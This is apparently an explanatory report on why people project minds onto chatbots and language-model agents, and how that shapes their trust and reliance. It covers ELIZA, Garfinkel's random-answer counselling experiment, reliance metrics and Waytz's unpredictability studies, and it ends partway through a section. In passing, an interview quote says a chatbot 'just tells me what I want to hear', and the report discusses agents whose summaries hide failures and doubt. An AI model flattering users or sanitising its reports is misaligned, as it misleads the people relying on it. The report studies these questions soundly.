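# Anthropomorphic projection onto language-model agents and its effect on trust in their output

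## What anthropomorphism, projection and trust mean here

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, especially mental states such as beliefs, feelings and intentions, to something that is not human. People have long done this with animals, storms and machines. They do it readily with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because those programs produce fluent text. Someone who gets an odd reply from a chatbot may explain it as boredom or evasiveness, as they would with a colleague, and that guess can affect whether they check the next answer.

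### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. A user typed a sentence, and the program typed a reply. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained that the program scanned the sentence for keywords and kept the one with the highest rank. Each keyword had templates for splitting a sentence into parts and rules for reassembling some of them into a reply. For example, given "It seems that you hate me", a template that looked for "you" with "me" somewhere after it isolated "hate", and a rule inserted that word into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If the program found no keyword, it printed an empty remark such as "Please go on" or a reply it had built from an earlier sentence and stored.

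The keywords and rules were stored in a separate script, and the most famous script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns the patient's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a patient will accept a therapist who seems to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies this assumption, and that speakers defend it by crediting their partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability. He called all of this "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

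Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, according to a 2026 profile of Weizenbaum in Smithsonian magazine. The best-known story, though, is about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew it wasn't human. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. David Berry collected Weizenbaum's published versions of the story in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024). Weizenbaum concluded in 1976 that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", and he spent much of his later career criticizing computing.

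This is weak evidence, because it is a single anecdote told by the woman's employer, and she may not have wanted him to read what she typed. Archival records also indicate that someone edited the best-known ELIZA conversation before publication. The Eliza Archaeology project found different versions of it and hand-edited records. In a version from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with "father", which the printed version changes to "mother".

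*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) offers a less alarming reading of what the users did. It argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, and that the illusion of understanding doesn't require an abnormal error by the user. People constantly assign meaning to what they read, often get it wrong, and usually correct themselves easily. If Shrager is right, we need to explain why some mistaken readings persist when the correction is available, as it was to the secretary.

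The tendency is now called the ELIZA effect. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define it as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. Applying this definition requires judging what the mechanisms do justify, which was easy for ELIZA because anyone could read the script, but people disagree about it for current models.

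### Three meanings of "projection"

The sociologist Sherry Turkle wrote in 1997 that a little interactivity causes people to "project our own complexity onto the undeserving object", a line quoted by the Eliza Archaeology project. Projection in this loose sense means seeing a mind in a thing. Psychoanalysts use the word more narrowly, for a defence in which a person who cannot admit to a wish or feeling attributes it to somebody else, as when an angry man finds everyone around him hostile. Social psychologists use it for the more ordinary habit of assuming that other people resemble oneself.

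Experiments on people and machines are relevant to social projection and to projection in the loose sense. They provide little evidence about projection in the psychoanalytic sense, because they measure people's guesses about a machine's behaviour and their ratings of its mind, neither of which shows what a person is refusing to admit.

Social projection is the easiest to measure, since a researcher can ask people what they would do and then what they expect the machine to do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) did this with 300 people in the United States. The participants made nine choices about money, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted the average choice of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model instructed to choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the actual average.

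In the 100-token problem, people gave away 27 tokens on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32. Its actual average was 49. He and colleagues turn such gaps into a score:

$$1 - \frac{|P - Y|}{|P - Y| + |P - X|}$$

where P is the average prediction, Y the model's average choice and X the average choice of the participants themselves. A score of 1 means that the predictions matched the model, and 0 means that they matched human beings. Here the two distances are about 17 and 4, which gives a score of roughly 0.2. That was the best result of the nine. The worst was 0.08.

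Those averages show that people expected the model to behave like a typical human, but the same data show that each person also expected it to behave like them. In the 100-token problem, participants who gave 10 tokens more than average predicted about 3.5 tokens more for GPT-4o, and the link held in every problem. It also held for a gift problem in which participants were asked only to predict, so they were not just repeating a remembered answer. When He and colleagues asked 300 other people to predict the choices of fellow participants, the link was only slightly stronger. Experience with AI tools made no clear difference.

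People can expect GPT-4o to make human-like choices without believing it has a mind. He and colleagues allow that participants might expect such choices because engineers design these models to behave like people, or might fall back on a human guess for want of a better one. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and newer models may behave more as people expect. He and colleagues think the self-centred part of the error will last longer, since people who differ from one another cannot all be right about the same model.

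He and colleagues show in a simple mathematical model that projection leads people to delegate too much to AI, and that a better AI can then leave its user worse off. As a made-up example, suppose that a person who acts on a default, without studying the problem, loses 1 unit on average, and that the loss from a wrong action is the square of the error. Delegating to an AI whose answers are off by 2.1 would mean a loss of 4.41. A user who perceives only half of that error expects a loss of about 1.1, which is more than 1, and so keeps the decision. If the AI improves until it is off by 1.9, the true loss from delegating is still 3.61, but the user now expects about 0.9 and delegates, unless studying the problem would mean an even smaller loss. A user who delegates after the improvement loses 3.61, compared with at most 1 before it.

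### When people see a mind in a machine

People do not anthropomorphise everything, or all the time. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed three factors to explain the variation:

- *Elicited agent knowledge* is what a person already knows about human beings, when it comes easily to mind and seems to apply.
- *Effectance motivation* is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. Researchers have tested it with machines that behave unpredictably.
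- *Sociality motivation* is the desire for contact with others, so the theory predicts more anthropomorphism among people who lack it.

The knowledge factor involves social projection. Epley and colleagues, quoted in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024), describe knowledge of humans, and of oneself in particular, as a "readily accessible base for induction" about unknown agents. The same position paper notes that anthropomorphism ranges from a figure of speech to really attributing emotion or thought to the system. An engineer who says that a model "got confused" may mean only that its output went wrong. But experts face the same pressures to anthropomorphize as everyone else, and a listener cannot always tell whether such a remark is meant literally.

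Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish "humanlikeness", the features a designer gave the machine, from "anthropomorphism", what an observer attributes to it. In their example, a robot with eyes backs away when a person approaches. One onlooker may think it is frightened and another that it is politely making room, though the robot and its movement are the same in both cases. With chatbots, the design features are mostly verbal. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, call them anthropomorphic cues and list first-person pronouns, phrases such as "I think" and "I feel", names, voices and avatars.

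The qualities people attribute to a system also vary. Freire and colleagues summarise two dimensions that psychologists use to sort these attributions. *Agency* covers planning, self-control, communication and moral action. *Experience* covers feelings such as pain, pleasure and hunger. A reader can believe that a chatbot does a great deal of planning and still find it absurd that it might feel pain. Researchers who ask only whether a system seems "human-like" combine the two dimensions, which matters if trust correlates with one and not the other.

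People can treat a machine socially without holding any belief about its mind, so a user who thanks a chatbot does not necessarily think it can be pleased. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply social rules to computers, such as returning a favour, even though they know and say that computers are not people. Ferrario and colleagues describe this idea as one of the main traditions behind current research. Nass and Youngme Moon explained the behaviour as a mindless habit, triggered by a few features such as words on a screen and a machine that responds. Researchers who repeated some of the early experiments about thirty years later found that people no longer reacted to desktop computers in this way, so the habit may depend on how familiar a technology is.

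### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system produces. People often have one without the other. An accountant may trust a model and still check every figure because the firm requires it, while a colleague with a deadline in ten minutes sends off output they do not trust. Ferrario and colleagues observe that "trust" often serves in the literature as shorthand for discussions of reliance and trustworthiness, so it helps to check what a study measured before accepting that it found an effect on trust.

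Calibration is how closely trust or confidence matches actual reliability. If a model gets 80% of questions right, a user who expects 95% over-trusts it, and one who expects 50% under-trusts it. But a user who knows the model is right 80% of the time, and therefore accepts a random 80% of its answers, will still accept most of its mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, uses a stricter standard: reliance is appropriate when a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

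Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned that standard into two numbers. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. *Relative AI reliance* looks only at cases where the person began wrong and the advice was correct, and gives the share in which the person switched to the correct answer. *Relative self-reliance* looks only at cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong. It gives the share in which the person kept their answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes them out as ratios of counts:

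$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switched to correct advice}}{\text{began wrong, advice correct}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{kept correct answer}}{\text{began right, advice wrong}}$$

The ideal is 1 on both, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains.

Suppose a moderator judges whether each of 40 product reviews is genuine or fake. The moderator's first answer and the AI's answer are both right in 20 cases and both wrong in 5. In another 10 cases, the moderator's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right. The moderator switches in 7 of these, so relative AI reliance is 7/10, or 0.7. In the last 5 cases, the moderator's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. The moderator keeps the first answer in 2 of these, so relative self-reliance is 2/5, or 0.4. The table compares this moderator with three others judging the same 40 reviews.

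| Moderator | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| The moderator above | 0.7 | 0.4 | 29 |
| Accepts all advice | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Tells good advice from bad | 1 | 1 | 35 |

The moderator who accepts everything the AI recommends gets one more review right than the one who sometimes resists, but catches none of the AI's errors. Anyone looking only at accuracy would miss this problem until the AI received a kind of review it handled badly. Following an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself is called automation bias.

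Both measures require the person to answer first without help. Many people consult a chatbot because they have no answer yet, and in those cases researchers have to use cruder counts, such as how often people accept outputs the researchers know to be wrong.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Engineers first train the model to predict very large amounts of human writing, then train it further so that its replies suit the people who use it. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before the final answer, and they produce this *reasoning text* the same way.

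The software usually picks tokens with some randomness, favouring the likelier ones, so the same prompt can yield different answers. One problem He and colleagues gave GPT-4o was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. The model gave the token for cooperation a probability of about 10%, so it would cooperate in about one in ten answers drawn from those probabilities. A user who got one answer of each kind might wonder what had changed the model's mind, even though the prompt and the probabilities were the same both times. Such variation is one source of *anomalies*, meaning text that does not fit what the reader expected: a contradiction, an irrelevant turn, an invented fact, or a sudden change of tone.

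A model becomes an *agent* when software lets it act. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a program. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Calling a model an agent does not imply that it has agency in the psychologists' sense. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives and limits. An *operator* is anyone who directs or relies on a model or agent, at work or at home.

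An operator seldom reads everything an agent writes. *Sanitised output* is this report's working term for output from which training, filtering, summarising or editing has removed the signs of error, doubt or process before the operator sees it. An agent might try two repairs to a program that both fail, write that it is unsure of the cause, and then find a third that passes the tests. If the operator receives only a line saying the program now works, that line is sanitised output. It may well be accurate, but the operator cannot see the two failures or the doubt.

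## How readers make sense of odd or contradictory machine text

Some odd or contradictory text still reaches readers after training and editing. A chatbot may contradict what it wrote a minute earlier or answer a question nobody asked, and the reader has to interpret it. Readers have years of practice doing this with other people, who mishear, ramble and change the subject.

### Repair in ordinary conversation

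Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk turn by turn, use the word *repair* for the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages which found that someone began a repair about once every 1.4 minutes on average.

*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes the basic sequence as three positions. In the first, for example, a user asks a chatbot for a dinner without meat. In the second, the chatbot replies with a recipe for fish pie, and the user can see that "without meat" was too loose. In the third, the user types "no fish either", which corrects the misunderstanding. But the user corrects it only if the reply looks wrong. If the reply looks right, or the user finds a way to read it as right, the next step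 builds on the mistake.

People easily find a sensible reading of an odd reply because they expect whatever follows a question to be an answer. If someone asks a colleague, "Are you coming on Friday?" and the colleague says, "My sister's visiting," the person asking takes that as a no. According to *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023), listeners treat anything that follows a question as somehow relevant unless the speaker marks it as something else.

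### Garfinkel's yes-no experiments

Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried giving people answers that had no connection to their questions. He first did this in 1946. A later version of the experiment appears in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (Garfinkel, 2019), a paper he wrote for a congress in 1959. The full text was published sixty years later.

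Ten undergraduates took part, one at a time. They believed that the Department of Psychiatry was exploring new ways to advise people on personal problems, and that the man on the intercom was a student counsellor in training. Each student described a problem and then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. The "counsellor" answered each one from the next room after a standard pause. The student then unplugged the intercom, recorded comments in private, plugged it back in and asked the next question. Garfinkel had fixed the order of the answers beforehand from a table of random numbers, and every student who asked the same number of questions got the same series.

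The two published transcripts begin with the same nine answers: no, yes, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no. Each student took the answers he received as advice about his own life. One was Jewish and wanted to know whether to keep dating a girl who was not, since his father seemed unhappy about it. The other was doing badly in physics and wondered about changing to mathematics.

The counsellor told the first student that he should stop dating the girl. Two questions later, the counsellor told him to continue, even if his father's consent was insincere. Surprised, the student decided that the counsellor didn't know his father well enough. Later he asked whether the couple should tell their future children about the religious difference or let them believe that the family had always had one religion. The counsellor answered no. The student took this as a reply to the second half of his question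 and said he agreed that the children ought to be told.

The counsellor told the physics student that he could improve his study habits, and five questions later that he could not develop good ones. In his summary, the student said that his habits would never improve as much as he would like, which is consistent with both answers. He also concluded that he would never get a degree. He wanted to be an inventor, and he remembered having felt all along that inventors don't need one. When the counsellor said only "My answer is no", the student would report that "he says I shouldn't come to school and study", adding the content of his own question to the refusal. Garfinkel found this way of reporting answers very common.

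All ten students got through the session without trouble. When answers clashed, students decided that the adviser had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind or did not understand the problem well enough, or that they themselves had phrased the question badly. Some waited for later answers to clarify an earlier one. Others asked a further question to find out what the adviser "had in mind". In most of these cases, the students made sense of the contradictions by attributing knowledge and intentions to the adviser.

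Garfinkel called the procedure the *documentary method of interpretation*, a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A person treats each remark as evidence of an underlying pattern and uses the pattern to decide what the remark means, so a single awkward answer seldom overturns the pattern. Students who suspected a trick still interpreted the answers this way, hearing each one as a sign of deceit. They were still assuming that someone chose the answers, and they found it very hard to grasp that the answers were random. They were also reluctant to act on their suspicion. The suspicion faded when the answers made good sense, and was least likely to last when they matched what the student already thought and preferred. When Garfinkel explained the deception, the students were deeply embarrassed, and surprised at how much of the advice they had supplied themselves.

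Garfinkel's study was a demonstration with ten students at one university. He had no comparison group that received real advice, and he did not count how many students made each kind of repair. The students also had good reason to expect sensible answers from a counsellor who had promised to do his best. The study shows that people can construct coherent advice when none was given, and how they do it, but it does not show how often they would do so elsewhere.

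### Garfinkel's work with ELIZA and LYRIC

Because the answers in the yes-no experiment carried no information, Garfinkel knew that any sense in the exchange came from the student. Similarly, an investigator could read ELIZA's script and see exactly what the program contributed. In a 1966 grant proposal to the US Air Force, Garfinkel suggested studying conversations between people and machines under different conditions, for example by telling some users that their partner was a person.

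At Harvard in 1967 and 1968, Garfinkel worked on ELIZA with Michael McGuire, Stephen Lorch and Gardner Quarton, who had collaborated with Weizenbaum. In a recorded discussion from March 1968, he argued that the program supplies only half of each exchange. He compared the user to a second violinist, without whom nobody can make sense of the first violinist's part. Weizenbaum had explained how the program worked to remove its mystery. Garfinkel agreed that there was no mystery in the code, but he thought what users did with the replies was interesting.

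Back at UCLA in 1969, Garfinkel turned to LYRIC, a program that Leonard and Gloria Silvern had developed to teach students physics and mathematics. He and his student William Korn deliberately tried to disrupt it. In one run, Garfinkel typed little more than "Uh", "Well" and promises that he was about to say something, until the words "MACHINE DOWN" appeared. In another, Korn answered the program's questions with the words of a Beatles song, and it eventually printed an apology and signed off. Korn also wrote new scripts. One replied "Your what?" when a sentence contained "my", so a user who mentioned problems with "my mother" got a ridiculous answer. Two others randomised the replies, creating a typed version of the yes-no experiment.

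Fifteen LYRIC trial runs survive in Garfinkel's archive. The project probably stopped because the funding never came. The runs show that he meant to study sense-making with machines by disrupting the exchange and watching how people try to repair it, but they include no results on how unsuspecting users cope.

### What people assume about a conversation partner

Garfinkel explained this persistence by a set of background assumptions he called *trust conditions*. Each party to a conversation assumes that both follow the same rules and that the other assumes this too. Each also treats the other as competent until shown otherwise. This differs from trust in a system's output, because a user can doubt a chatbot's facts and still assume that its reply is an attempt to answer the question.

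One of these habits is to *let it pass*, which means leaving an unclear remark alone in the expectation that later turns will clear it up. Garfinkel had his students do the opposite and demand explanations of ordinary remarks. *Experiencing the Future Mundane* (2024) retells an exchange in which someone mentions a flat tyre and the student asks what they mean. The people questioned became upset, because normal conversation depends on leaving a great deal vague. Letting things pass saves time with a friend, who will probably notice if a misunderstanding starts to matter, but a chatbot may write several more paragraphs based on the misunderstanding.

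After several failed attempts at repair, people stop treating their partner as competent, as callers do with an automated phone line that keeps offering the wrong menu. The theory doesn't specify how many attempts this takes, but users sometimes set their own limits. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about breakdowns with chatbots. One gives up on feedback if the system "gets basic things wrong more than twice", and another abandons a task if it isn't working within 15 to 20 minutes.

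Language models can delay this judgment because their replies to corrections usually look like repairs. An interviewee in Sharma and colleagues' study described a chatbot that apologised and then repeated the same answer. Ole Pütz and colleagues argue that chatbots get through conversational trouble by using their human partners' feedback, without understanding what is going on. On that view, a successful repair mainly shows that the user gave a good correction.

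The philosopher Paul Grice offered another explanation for why listeners assume a speaker is sensible. His *cooperative principle* holds that people in a conversation expect one another to contribute what its purpose requires. He divided this into four maxims: a contribution should be truthful and well supported (quality), relevant (relation), clear (manner), and as informative as needed but no more (quantity). When a remark appears to break a maxim, listeners first look for a meaning that would make it cooperative.

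If a client asks a lawyer whether a contract is safe to sign and the lawyer replies that the typing is very neat, the client hears a warning. That inference depends on the lawyer having understood the question, known the answer and chosen not to give it directly. A chatbot that produces the same sentence may just have continued the text poorly, with no warning intended. Users do seem to expect relevance and clarity from machines. Sharma and colleagues cite a study of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa by Panfili and colleagues, in which people experienced off-topic replies as breaches of both.

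In Grice's account, a listener works out what the speaker must have intended. Garfinkel's students did this too, but they also changed their own questions to suit the answers, which Grice's maxims don't explain. Garfinkel's account therefore better fits long conversations, where the reader can revise both sides of the exchange.

### Five ways to resolve an anomaly

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about a long lease. The chatbot first gives the notice period as three months, and a few replies later as six. The tenant could respond in any of these ways:

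| Response | What the tenant thinks | What the tenant does |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Nothing, having missed the difference or let it pass | Uses the latest figure |
| Reinterprets it | Three months must be for tenants and six for landlords | Gives three months' notice |
| Blames the prompt | "I asked that badly" | Rewords the question |
| Supplies a motive or mood | "It's being cautious now" | Treats six months as a safe upper limit |
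| Judges it unreliable | "It doesn't know" | Opens the lease |

The second tenant may well be right, since some leases set different periods for landlord and tenant, but only the last tenant finds out whether this lease does.

The frequency of each response is hard to estimate because readers who miss an anomaly or explain it away type nothing about it. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest count of visible trouble, covering 249,834 conversations with Claude in April and May 2026. An automated classifier found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of them. Users actively tried to fix it in 78.7% of those cases. The most common approach was direct repair, such as correcting the output or supplying missing material (49.7%), followed by rewording the request (22.3%).

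An earlier count makes users look much less alert. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which only about 4% contained feedback on the output. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. A user who pastes in a missing document counts as repairing friction but has not given feedback on an answer.

Some readers ignore odd or contradictory text. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices made charts with ChatGPT. One said that it can "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong", yet participants rarely verified its output and tended to react only once something looked wrong. Some reported high trust even though their charts averaged 2.4 design flaws. One of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees described checking the overall structure and relying on "a gut check", and another copies and pastes when short of time. These users know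 that errors occur, but that knowledge does little to help them spot a particular one.

Garfinkel's students remain the best evidence that readers reinterpret odd or contradictory text, because he had them comment aloud after every answer. Chat logs contain no such commentary, so a researcher who reads the tenant's log would see two figures and no complaint, and could not tell whether the tenant had missed the contradiction or resolved it.

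Users sometimes blame their own prompts for a chatbot's errors. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that users attributed the error to their own input or behaviour in about 12% of responses to factual errors, 10% of responses to biased ones, and 4% of responses to hallucinations, where the chatbot had invented something. Self-blame is often partly fair. Shao and colleagues traced 42% of friction to a vague request that the model then misread. They also found that friction ended productively in 81.5% of the conversations where users challenged the model's reasoning, while rewording the request was more often unproductive than other responses. This doesn't prove that challenging works better, since people may challenge a model mostly on subjects they already know.

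Readers sometimes explain odd machine text by giving the model a motive or mood. A study by Safronov and Maroon, cited in *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), found that users can take a model's silence after an error as abandonment or social withdrawal, though a dropped connection would produce the same silence. Other remarks are harder to classify. A person interviewed by Sharma and colleagues complained that ChatGPT "just tells me what I want to hear", which describes a flatterer but may also accurately describe behaviour that the model's training encouraged. Experiments on unpredictable machines test more directly whether odd behaviour leads people to see a mind.

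Some readers judge the system unreliable, and the kind of error affects how they react. In *Who's Sorry Now*, hallucinations led to outright distrust in about 18% of responses, twice the share for factual errors. In another 20%, people accepted that AI makes mistakes, and in a further 20% they made their trust depend on how the system performed in future. For biased output, the most common reaction, at 40%, was that the error was minor. A plainly invented fact therefore seems harder to excuse than a slanted sentence. Among the students in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), wrong or contradictory output from ChatGPT predicted less continued engagement, though apologies predicted more.

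### Delusion or ordinary competence

Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA's users were deluded. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist whose 1995 discussion is the usual reference for the term "ELIZA effect", also treated the effect as a mistake about what the machine can do. On this view, explaining the program to users should correct the mistake, but the secretary in Weizenbaum's story already knew she was talking to a program.

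Garfinkel thought the users were interpreting the program's remarks the way competent speakers always interpret each other's. People can't see into another person's mind, so they have to work out what a remark means from its place in the exchange. He considered the meaning they arrive at a real social product, and left open whether the machine was intelligent. He reasoned similarly about witches in a 1964 argument with the sociologist Erving Goffman. Goffman held that sociologists should correct the belief in witches, and Garfinkel replied that their job was to explain how a community makes witches real for its members.

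Although Weizenbaum spoke of delusion, he also recognized that people can keep a conversation going without fully understanding each other. In an interview that Shrager quotes, he gave the example of people talking at a cocktail party. He said that this is "not cheating" and that it is a necessary mechanism, because nobody can probe every remark to its limit.

Garfinkel better explains how the users behaved. His explanation accounts for the secretary, and for why ordinary intelligent people go on making sense of a program they know to be simple. But he deliberately doesn't address whether the advice is correct. An operator needs to know that too, because people can use an ordinary skill to make sense of advice and still end up with a false belief.

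Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2025), in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, combine the two positions. They describe an entomology teacher and amateur clarinettist who has to teach music history without knowing enough about it. He gives vague but credible replies, and his students build on them. Each exchange is normal classroom talk, but together they lead the students to see him, wrongly, as an expert. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini call this a *social misattribution*, which means crediting someone with a role that requires abilities they lack. They argue that the same thing happens when chatbots play roles.

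### What random answers can show about language models

A modern model's answers are not random. They depend closely on the question and are often correct, so Garfinkel's result can't show that the sense people find in them is imaginary. It does show that the feeling of having received a sensible answer is weak evidence that one has. As a made-up example, suppose that a reader finds 95% of informed answers sensible, and also 90% of random ones. If the two kinds are equally likely to begin with, then finding an answer sensible raises the chance that it is informed from 50% to only about 51%:

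$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 0.51$$

The real figures for chatbots are surely further apart than this, because "yes" and "no" are about as vague as answers can be. *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies* compares language models with horoscopes and divination, which also leave the reader to fit general words to a particular life. But a model's reply can be much more specific, and may include a clause, a date or a court case that the reader can look up. A random paragraph about leases would also be far harder to fit to a question about physics than a random "no".

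Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2024), in *Large language models in everyday life*, suggest that the spread of these models may be the greatest "natural experiment in human sense-making" since Garfinkel's. This natural experiment lacks Garfinkel's main control, which was knowing that the answers contributed nothing. An observer of a chatbot conversation cannot easily separate what the model contributed from what the reader did. An experimenter could restore some of that control by occasionally substituting a reply to someone else's question and counting how often people noticed.

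The parallel is closest when a model contradicts itself only because software picks its words partly at random. A user who concludes that the model has reconsidered, or now understands the problem better, is explaining the contradiction as Garfinkel's students explained answers drawn from a table of random numbers. The students were also least likely to keep doubting when the answers agreed with them, and several of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed complained that chatbots agree with them even when they are wrong.

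## Why unpredictable machines are credited with minds

Garfinkel's students explained contradictory answers by supposing that the adviser had learned more or changed his mind. They may have done this because puzzling behaviour is easier to follow when attributed to a mind. People have far more practice at predicting other people than at predicting machines, so someone trying to predict a strange machine can fall back on what they know about people.

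This is the effectance factor in the three-factor theory, which predicts that people should see more mind in a machine when its behaviour makes less sense. The philosopher David Hume made a similar argument about religion in 1757. He thought people who were ignorant of causes and anxious about the future came to believe in invisible powers with thoughts and passions. In a later chapter, *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, the psychologist Adam Waytz uses Hume's words to describe the state that makes people want to understand and predict, and calls this motivation a major determinant of anthropomorphism.

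The early evidence was only suggestive. In one study, people rated an unpredictable dog as more human-like than a predictable one, and those with a strong desire for control rated both dogs higher. But the dogs may have differed in other ways, such as how attractive they were. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) ran six studies to test more directly whether unpredictability makes things seem more human-like.

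### Faulty computers and unpredictable gadgets

In the first study, 49 students rated how often their computer had problems and how much it seemed to "have a mind of its own". The two ratings had a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Another 63 students judged whether their computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires, and this judgment had a correlation of 0.34 with how often it had problems. These correlations can't show that the faults caused the impression, because people who know little about computers might both have more trouble with them and be more likely to describe them in human terms.

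The second study varied how predictable a device was while keeping the device the same. Thirty-two people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner could program Clocky to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, it did one or the other. Each person read unpredictable descriptions of half the gadgets and predictable descriptions of the rest, and Waytz and colleagues swapped the halves for other participants. They told everyone to take the questions literally, then asked whether each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions.

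Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets higher for mind but lower for attractiveness and efficiency, so they were not just giving higher marks to gadgets they liked.

In the third study, 23 people rated similar gadgets while lying in a brain scanner. The unpredictable gadgets produced more activity around the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area people use when they think about other minds. Activity there also rose and fell with activity in other regions linked to thinking about minds. Waytz and colleagues found no extra activity in a region that responds to lifelike movement, or in the regions that earlier studies had linked to unpredictability. They concluded that seeing a mind in a gadget may be more than a figure of speech.

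The scans are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, because the same area is also involved in processing rewards and in noticing that a prediction was wrong, as Waytz and colleagues acknowledge. The participants had also memorised which gadgets were unpredictable and passed a quiz on this before the scan. The only question they then answered was whether each gadget had "a mind of its own", a phrase English speakers also use for objects that merely behave erratically, such as a supermarket trolley that veers left. The second study is better on this point because it also included questions about consciousness and emotions.

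### A robot that answered at random

The fourth study comes closest to a conversation with a chatbot. Fifty-five visitors to a Chicago science museum used a computer to put ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. As in Garfinkel's experiment, the answers were unrelated to the questions. One group received five yeses and five noes in random order, a second received eight yeses and two noes, and a third received two yeses and eight noes. Waytz and colleagues treated the even mixture as unpredictable and the uneven ones as predictable.

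The table gives the average ratings of mind in this study, in the two gadget studies and in a fifth study that paid people to make predictions. A rating of 1 meant "not at all". The effect size *d* gives the size of a difference in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary, while *r* is on the same scale as a correlation.

| What people rated | People | Scale | Average ratings of mind | Reported effect size |
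|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets, by questionnaire | 32 | 1 to 7 | Predictable 1.69, unpredictable 2.02 | *d* = 1.03 |
| Gadgets, in a scanner | 23 | 1 to 5 | Predictable 1.58, unpredictable 2.73 | *d* = 1.36 |
| Asimo's answers | 55 | 1 to 5 | Mostly no 1.26, mostly yes 1.57, evenly mixed 1.87 | *r* = 0.34 |
| Videos of a robot | 63 | 1 to 7 | Unpaid 1.65, paid to predict 2.20 | *d* = 0.56 |

All of these averages are below the middle of the scale, so on the whole people denied that the machines had minds, and unpredictability made them deny it a little less firmly. The reported effect size for the gadget questionnaire makes the result look bigger than it was. The gap was a third of a point on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation of the ratings.

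The Asimo result has further weaknesses. Participants rated Asimo clearly higher when its answers were evenly mixed than when they were mostly no, but the difference between evenly mixed and mostly yes was small enough to be chance. The theory also holds that people see minds in things in order to understand them, yet the three groups felt they understood Asimo's thought process about equally well. Waytz and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the question was about the software.

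The ratings have another possible explanation. People who ask ten different questions seldom expect the same answer to nearly all of them. A robot that keeps answering no may seem stuck, while one that gives a mixture may seem to be considering each question. If so, people attributed more mind to the robot that gave mixed answers because it seemed responsive. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing mixed answers that were correct with ones that were random.

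### Paying people to predict

An erratic gadget may remind people of a person because they think of humans as unpredictable. Waytz and colleagues checked this by asking 39 other people which kind of movement was more typical of a human, and 24 chose predictable movement. But when asked which kind of behaviour in a device would remind them more of a human, 17 chose unpredictable and 15 chose predictable, so the check doesn't rule out the explanation.

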